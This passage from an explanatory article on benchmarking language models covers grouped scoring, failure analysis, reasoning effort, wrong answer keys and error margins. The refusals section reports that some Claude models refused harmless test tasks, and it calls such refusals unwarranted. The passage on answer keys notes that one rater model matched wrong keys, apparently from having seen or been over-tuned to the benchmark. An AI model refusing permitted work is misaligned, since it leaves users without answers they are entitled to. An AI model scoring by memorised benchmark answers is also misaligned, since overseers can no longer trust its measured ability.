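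If models from three companies all fail a question, the question itself may be faulty. The spatial variant had passed the audit, but the researchers have no record of how many people could solve it, because their human check covered only seeds. They had Claude Fable 5.2 review the failures, and it flagged only about 3% of the wrong answers as possibly right. Faulty questions are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures, although Fable was given the reference answer, which may have biased it toward marking other answers wrong.

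Misread pictures explain the failures better. Fable also sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% of them to visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Pictures appear in 58% of the questions, so wrong answers must have been at least about twice as common on those as on text questions. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In 16%, which came from only 53 questions, the mistake involved something partly hidden or overlapping, such as keys bunched on a ring.

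Objects overlap more in some pictures than in others, even within a group. If the keys overlap in only one of four pictures, many models might fail that question and pass the rest, which matches the results. The models would then be missing only the ability to count overlapping keys, which is narrower than the skill the group was meant to test. An evaluator could check this by writing new groups in which every picture has overlapping objects. Models that can't count overlapping objects should fail every question in these groups.

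The labels for these causes are approximate. Fable read only one wrong answer for each question that a model failed, and the researchers spot-checked its labels but did not fully validate them. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84% of cases and put the share of visual errors at 72%. Both judges were also among the models tested.

People and models found different questions hard. People did best on the visual seeds, with 84% right, and worst on the rule-based ones, with 76%. The models' scores ranged from 83% on visual seeds to 98% on rule-based ones. Across 19 skills, the rankings for people and models had a correlation of −0.64. Many human errors were clerical, as when three of four people missed or added a letter while listing the capital letters in a sentence. The percentages for people cover all 315 seeds, including those the researchers later removed, so only the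 order of the categories is comparable.

Some failures were unrelated to pictures. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or accepted a false premise. Smaller models also made mistakes when following simple procedures on text. In 42 of 132 such cases, the model worked out the right result and then wrote a different final answer.

### The effect of more reasoning

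Most of these models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text they write for themselves before answering. Kelly and colleagues compared each model's highest setting with its low one. These are family pass^4 scores, in percent, on all 136 groups, the 40 rule-based groups and the 51 groups in the main visual category:

| | All, low | All, highest | Rule-based, low | Rule-based, highest | Visual, low | Visual, highest |
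|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3 | 92.4 | 57.2 | 98.3 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1 | 80.5 | 55.1 | 97.5 | 66.8 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 86.8 | 85.8 | 95.8 | 97.5 | 81.8 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 70.2 | 68.9 | 85.5 | 93.3 | 62.1 | 47.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.3 | 67.6 | 43.9 | 85.3 | 35.9 | 55.7 |

More reasoning raised scores far more on rule-based question groups than on visual ones. Gemini 4 Carbon gained 42 points on rule-based groups and three on visual ones. The average gain across the 18 models was 28.5 points on following constraints, such as a ban on certain words, and 1.9 points on counting objects. Writing out the steps helps a model keep track of a procedure, but it doesn't help much if the model has misread the picture.

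Some models are exceptions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained almost 20 points on visual groups, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen lost 14. Hydrogen's loss is about seven groups, so part of it could be chance.

With more reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's pass^4 rose from 90.7% to 97.5%, while its pass@4 stayed at 97.9%. The extra reasoning removed most of its occasional errors, but it still failed about as many questions on all four attempts.

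Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing overall from its highest reasoning setting, perhaps because its low setting already allows a good deal of reasoning. At low effort, Neon wrote an average of 787 tokens (short pieces of text) before answering, while GPT-6.2 Astra wrote 14. Companies count tokens differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Even a little reasoning can raise a score substantially. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort.

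### Refusals and cut-off answers

A model can also fail a group without giving a wrong answer. Of the 5,823 failed attempts, 3% were refusals, in which the company's safety system blocked the reply. Another 2% were answers cut off when the model reached its length limit. Technical faults in the test caused only five failures.

All the refusals came from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its attempts (about 53), all in just six groups. Counting these refusals as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%, just below the 67.6% of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model. Claude Haiku 5.5 had about 66 answers cut off, spread over 20 groups. Counting those and its few refusals as correct would raise its family score by only 4.0 points, probably because it would have failed many of those groups anyway.

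These corrections are generous because they assume the model would have answered correctly. That is doubtful for cut-off answers, since a model still reasoning at the limit may be stuck. Even so, counting every attempt without an answer as correct would only swap three pairs of adjacent models in the ranking of 18.

Whether to count refusals as failures depends on what the score is for. Kelly and colleagues count them because no model should refuse such harmless tasks, and a refusal does leave the user without an answer. But a refusal doesn't show whether the model can count mugs, so it is better to leave refusals out when comparing skills.

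### Selection, marking and the missing human score

Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they picked questions to expose models' weak points, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday tasks. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after question collection ended, and the other two came out in its final week, so the researchers did not write the questions to trip these particular models. But they used answers from tested models to audit the questions and choose which variants to drop, so the final selection depended partly on what these models got wrong.

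The choice of older models for the earlier stages may also have favoured OpenAI. Of the seven models used to select variants, three were Google's, three Anthropic's and one OpenAI's. If new models inherit weaknesses from their predecessors, the benchmark will contain more of the questions that Google's and Anthropic's models tend to get wrong. OpenAI's models took five of the top eight places, and how much of that lead comes from the selection can't be determined from the published results.

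For some tasks, an evaluator can test every case instead of selecting questions. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) defines a model's zero-error horizon as the largest problem size up to which the model makes no mistakes. A horizon of 99 for multiplication means that the model gets all 9,801 products of two numbers from 1 to 99 right. This rule is even stricter than a group score, but it only works where a program can list all the questions, so it can't be used for questions about photographs of mugs.

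A single language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked the answers. The rejected answers that Fable considered possibly right make up about 0.3% of all answers. If Gemini wrongly rejected that share of a flawless model's answers at random, the model would fail between 4% and 5% of groups. In practice, Gemini would probably repeat its mistakes on the same few questions, so the model would fail fewer groups. Fable reviewed only answers that Gemini had rejected, so the number of wrong answers Gemini accepted is unknown.

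Unlike *NaturalBench*, the benchmark also has no group score for people. People answered 90.8% of the 136 final seeds correctly, but this figure is inflated because the researchers had removed every seed that more than one of the four people got wrong. The twelve best models all did better than that on single attempts. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly and their errors were unrelated, they would get a whole group of four right 68% of the time and all 16 attempts right only 21% of the time. Real people's errors are probably related, and someone answering the same question again would remember it, but the calculation shows that we can't assume people would get a perfect family score either. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions about everyday situations, reports a human average of 83.7%, from only nine participants. It averages each model's accuracy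 over five runs, so an occasional mistake barely lowers a model's score.

### ObviousBench

Evaluators had already tried repeating easy questions. In July 2026, Allcock released ObviousBench, a benchmark of short questions with objective answers that a careful person can work out directly. An early version of its website, *Where obvious tasks still break language models*, lists tasks such as counting characters, changing spellings, arithmetic, ordering and negation. Kelly and colleagues cite it as one of the few benchmarks that test whether models succeed repeatedly. They say no earlier benchmark had combined repeated attempts with question variants across easy questions in both text and pictures.

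ObviousBench marks answers with fixed programs, which avoids the doubts about using a language model as the marker. Fixed programs are practical for checking a count or a spelling, but harder to use on the open-ended replies that some questions in *Humanity's First Exam* require. ObviousBench also scores correctness separately from format, so a model that adds unwanted text to a right answer doesn't lose marks on the main score.

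The tasks on ObviousBench's list resemble the rule-based groups in *Humanity's First Exam*, where the best models fail almost no questions at their highest effort. Such questions probably separate the strongest models mainly when those models reason very little, as when Gemini 4 Carbon's score on these groups fell to 55.1%. The draft results table on ObviousBench's website lists cost beside correctness, which is useful because a model that writes more before answering usually costs more to run.

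## Wrong answer keys, lucky guesses and too few groups

Even ObviousBench's marking programs compare each answer with an answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. A wrong key costs a good model one question in per-item scoring and a whole group in grouped scoring. If 2% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and the mistakes fall on questions at random, a model that never errs will score 98% on single questions but 0.98^4, or 92.2%, on groups of four. These are the best scores such a model could get:

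| Share of keys that are wrong | Single questions | Pairs | Groups of four | Groups of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 95.1% |
| 2% | 98% | 96.0% | 92.2% | 81.7% |
| 5% | 95% | 90.3% | 81.5% | 59.9% |
| 16% | 84% | 70.6% | 49.8% | 17.5% |

Asking each question several times doesn't lower these limits, because the key is equally wrong on every attempt.

With 2% of keys wrong, about 97% of the groups this flawless model failed would be near misses, and real models' failures look much the same. GPT-6.2 Astra's family score of 92.4% on *Humanity's First Exam* is almost exactly what the flawless model would get with 2% of keys wrong. That benchmark's keys are probably much more accurate than this, since Kelly and colleagues reviewed failures and flagged only about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly right. But evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether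 the errors are in the model's answers or in the keys, so they need to check the keys before they interpret a top model's near misses.

### How many keys are wrong

Some well-known benchmarks have had much higher error rates than the 2% in this example. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished and very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. By June, people had checked the flags, and the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. FrontierMath doesn't group its problems, but only about 11% of random groups of four original problems would have been free of errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores across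 the board but left the ranking of models similar.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, had similar problems. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question with help from language models. They approved 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the explanation of the answer, which doesn't affect scores. The table compares accuracy before and after the repairs, in percent, on the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only those whose wording or answer changed.

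| | All, before | All, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

The overall ranking again stayed the same, although GPT-5.2 went from third of these four to first on the changed questions. Some of the rise may come from the method, because the experts saw the models' answers while checking answer keys and writing repairs. The experts made the final decisions, but seeing those answers could have led them to favour changes that agreed with the models.

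*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) separately checked the same exam and found that 16 of 99 physics questions had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. At that rate, a flawless model would be marked right on every question in only about half of its groups of four.

The exam probably has so many wrong keys partly because its organisers screened out questions that leading models could answer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and a model answers 90% of the other 980 correctly. If the organisers keep only the questions the model appears to fail, they keep 20 with wrong keys and 98 with right ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 2% to 17%. Any benchmark that selects questions models fail, as *Humanity's First Exam* did, needs a careful audit afterwards.

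Cleaning a benchmark can also change how models rank. *BenchMarker* (2026) compared ten models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that removing badly written questions moved some models by up to two places. The effect was larger on a test in which models turn questions into database queries. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), the rankings before and after correction were only weakly correlated.

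Wrong answer keys can also hide real failures, because evaluators get used to blaming the benchmark for the last few percent of wrong answers. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity. Leading models of the time still failed some of the elementary word problems that remained.

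### Finding the bad keys

Checking every key by hand is expensive, so it helps to know where to look first. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions. On a sound question, stronger models match the key more often. On a question with a wrong key, they may match it less often, because they are more likely to find the real answer. The researchers describe this with a longer version of the earlier formula for the chance of a right answer:

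- chance of matching the key = c + (d − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here c is the chance for a very weak model, d is the chance for a very strong one, and a controls how steeply the curve rises between them. For each question, Land and Bikel fit one curve with d set to 100% and another with d set to 0%, and they flag the question if the second fits better.

The method flagged 874 questions, and 81% of these had either a wrong key or no single best answer. Among the 200 most suspicious, excluding questions with no single best answer, 95% had wrong keys. GPT-5.4 made these judgements after seeing other models' assessments, so they are not certain. Ranking questions by how much the ten strongest models disagreed with the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%. An evaluator with results from several strong models can therefore find many bad keys without fitting any curves.

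When a question fools strong models, the results show the same pattern as when its answer key is wrong. The spatial variant that 15 of 18 models failed in *Humanity's First Exam* would look suspicious on this test, and only a person who works out the answer can tell whether the key is wrong. If a group has spare variants, the evaluator can drop a faulty question without losing the group.

Land and Bikel also found that benchmark builders had copied mistakes from older datasets, sometimes into many generated variants. If a seed question's mistake carries over to all its variants, the wrong keys fall in the same groups. With 2% of keys wrong, a flawless model would then fail 2% of groups instead of 8%, but it would be marked wrong on every question in those groups. This looks like a missing skill and raises the within-group correlation (ICC).

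Known wrong answer keys can help show whether a model has learned a benchmark's answers, because it has little other reason to match them. One model trained to rate other models' answers agreed with 78% of the wrong keys, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suspect that the model had either seen the benchmark data or been tuned too closely to the benchmark.

### What guessing earns

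Grouped scoring most clearly improves on per-item scoring when models guess. Random answers to four-option questions are right 25% of the time, but they get every question right in only about 0.4% of groups of four, as with MMBench's rotations.

Suppose a model knows every answer in 60% of groups and nothing certain about the rest. Its accuracy depends on how well it guesses, and exam boards have a traditional correction for this:

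- corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/m) ÷ (1 − 1/m), where m is the number of options

The correction assumes that candidates guess blindly. The table shows how it compares with the group score when they don't:

| What the model does in the other 40% of groups | Accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of four options at random each time | 70% | 60% | 60.2% |
| Rules out two wrong options, then picks at random each time | 80% | 73.3% | 62.5% |
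| Picks one of four at random, then repeats that answer for the whole group | 70% | 60% | 70% |

In the first two cases, the group score stays close to 60%, the share of groups that the model can answer without guessing. The correction works only for blind guesses.

The last row applies when all the variants share an answer, as with rewordings. A model that repeats one lucky guess then gets the whole group right, so the group score is no better than plain accuracy at excluding lucky guesses. Using variants with different answers prevents this. Asking for a written answer instead of a choice also makes lucky guesses rarer, if many answers are plausible. Yes-or-no questions need more care, because random answers get 6.3% of groups of four entirely right even when the correct answers vary.

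### How many groups are enough?

The 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* form only 136 groups. If each group simply passes or fails, the uncertainty of the group score is:

- standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of groups)
- 95% margin = 1.96 × standard error

At a group score of 80%, the standard error is 3.4 points, which gives a margin of about ±7 points. Kelly and colleagues report ±6.4 points for Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 80.5%. Their margin is slightly smaller because the model attempts each question six times, so a group can earn a fraction of a pass. The same model's margin for per-item accuracy is ±1.7 points.

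Scores for single categories are much less certain. In the 18 groups on reasoning and language, three models tie for first at 88.9%, each with an interval from 72% to 100%. Reducing the margin on a group score of 80% to ±3 points would take about 680 groups, or 2,700 questions.

This problem also affects repeated attempts at the same question, because pass^k counts only complete sets. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) introduced XiangqiBench, a set of 119 endgames in Chinese chess. The model always starts from a position in which it can force checkmate, and must do so against a strong chess program. Each model made three attempts at every position. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 22.1% of its games but won all three attempts at only seven positions, so its pass^3 was 5.9%.

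The researchers then recalculated the scores on smaller random selections of positions. With ten positions, Gemini's pass^3 was zero in 50.6% of selections, and GPT-5.5's was zero in 75.5%. Even with no passes in ten positions, the true rate could be as high as about 28%, according to the Wilson interval, so a zero doesn't show that the model never wins reliably. The Wilson formula still works when a score is 0% or 100%, whereas the simpler formula above would give a margin of zero. Gemini's ordinary win rate also varied widely, from 3.3% to 43.3% in the middle 95% of selections.

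Per-item accuracy on grouped questions needs an adjustment of its own. The usual formula treats every answer as a separate piece of evidence, but four related questions may provide little more evidence than one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For each group, the evaluator takes every pair of different questions, multiplies how far their two scores are from the average, and adds up the results. Then:

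- clustered standard error = √(ordinary standard error² + sum over all groups ÷ number of questions²)

That sum counts each pair of questions twice, once in each order. If a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. When all groups have k questions, the clustered error is roughly the ordinary error times √(1 + (k − 1) × ICC). Kelly and colleagues measured ICCs of 0.09 to 0.20 for their twelve best models, which widens the margin of error on accuracy by 13% to 26%.

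The growth can be much larger than this. Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (the same problems in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (questions about shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

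A group score doesn't need this adjustment when each group counts once and the groups are unrelated. More attempts per question also reduce the noise, but can't remove all of it. In an example where success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, Miller finds that making six attempts instead of one cuts the variance of the accuracy by 56%, and that the most any number of attempts could cut is 67%. The rest of the variance comes from which questions are in the benchmark, so only more questions can reduce it. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make results steadier, because this changes the model's behaviour.

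### Comparing two models

A group score with a wider margin of error doesn't necessarily separate models less well, because the gaps between models widen too. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.2 points on accuracy. The margin for that difference is ±2.3 (the square root of the sum of the two models' squared margins), so the lead could be chance. On family pass^4, the lead is 11.9 points with a margin of ±7.7, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

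This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different questions. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because they tend to find the same questions hard and some of the noise cancels out:

- margin of the difference = √(margin A² + margin B² − 2 × correlation × margin A × margin B)

GPT-6.2 Sol scored 86.9% (±5.2) on family pass^4, 6.4 points ahead of Carbon, and the two models' intervals overlap. The margin of the difference is ±8.2 if their results are uncorrelated. If their results on the same groups have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to ±5.9 and the lead becomes statistically significant. Readers therefore can't rank two models by checking whether their intervals overlap.

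Under Miller's planning formula, a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a three-point difference in accuracy 80% of the time. To compare two models with group scores near 80% and whose results have a correlation of 0.5, it needs about 125 groups to detect a ten-point difference and 500 to detect a five-point one. A benchmark with 136 groups can therefore detect big differences but will often miss small ones. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does clustered and paired calculations of this kind from question-by-question results.

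### Steady progress and sudden jumps

Even with perfect answer keys and thousands of groups, a group score can misrepresent progress. If errors are independent, a rise in accuracy on single questions from 80% to 95% lifts the score on groups of four from 41% to 81%. A rise twice as large, from 20% to 50%, lifts the group score by only six points.

| Accuracy | Groups of four, independent errors | Groups of four, ICC of 0.2 | Groups of ten, independent errors |
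|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 41.0% | 51.6% | 10.7% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 85.6% | 59.9% |

A model whose accuracy on single questions rose steadily from year to year would seem to make no progress on groups of ten for a long time and then improve very quickly. Correlated errors make that improvement less sudden, but the group score still doesn't rise steadily.

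Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument about language models in general, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Other researchers had reported emergent abilities, which seemed to be absent in smaller models and then appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that many of these results came from all-or-nothing marking. A model doing a long addition, for instance, got credit only if every digit was right. When they gave models of the GPT-3 family credit for being close to the right answer, performance on arithmetic improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, even the smaller models scored above zero under all-or-nothing marking, so the apparent jump was also partly due to having too few questions to measure small successes.

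The usual reply is that the strict score may be the one that matters to users. A bank, for instance, can't use a total with one wrong digit. For such users, the model does become useful over a fairly short period, even if its underlying ability has grown steadily. Both points are right, but they apply to different decisions. Accuracy is better for judging how fast models are improving, and may give early warning of a jump in the group score, while the group score is better for judging whether someone can rely on a model now.

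### Partial credit in human exams

Exam designers face the same choice when they mark testlets, the sets of dependent questions whose effect Bradlow and colleagues modelled, and when they mark single questions with several right answers. *Pick-N Multiple Choice-Exams* (Bauer, Holzer and colleagues, 2011) compared ways of marking questions with several right answers, using 1,255 Munich medical students' responses to 180 such questions. Under all-or-nothing marking, a student earned the point only by choosing every right option and no wrong one. The alternatives gave part of a point for some of the right options.

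Partial credit made the exams more reliable, meaning they ranked students more consistently. All-or-nothing marking gives a student who missed one option the same score as a student who knew nothing, which loses information that would help rank them. The same should hold for models that often get part of a group right. But an exam mainly has to rank candidates, while a group score is also meant to show how often a model gets every question in a group right, which partial credit can't show. An evaluator can publish both scores, since they use the same answers.

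### What to report

Miller suggests printing the number of questions, the number of groups and the standard error beside every score. A group score needs more context than that. Most of it is available for Gemini 4 Carbon on *Humanity's First Exam*:

| What to report | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|
| Size of the test | 136 groups of four questions, six attempts at each |
| How the variants differ | Same skill with changed details, and the right answer may change |
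| Per-item accuracy, with a clustered margin | 95.6% ± 1.7 |
| Group score, and what counts as a pass | 80.5% ± 6.4, with four right attempts at every question |
| Independence baseline | 77.4% |
| Refusals and cut-off answers | None |
| Possible marking errors | About 0.3% of all answers, across 18 models |
| Group score for people | Not measured |

Results on a multiple-choice benchmark should also include the score expected from random guessing, and a comparison of models should include the paired difference with its margin of error. Scores by category are useful too, because Carbon did far better on rule-based groups than on visual ones. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose a single measure of how evenly a model performs across a benchmark's subjects, to be published beside its average score.

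The most useful addition would be a file with the mark for every attempt, labelled by question and group. Benchmark owners can publish it without revealing the questions, and anyone could then calculate a different group score, look for suspicious answer keys or compare two models properly.
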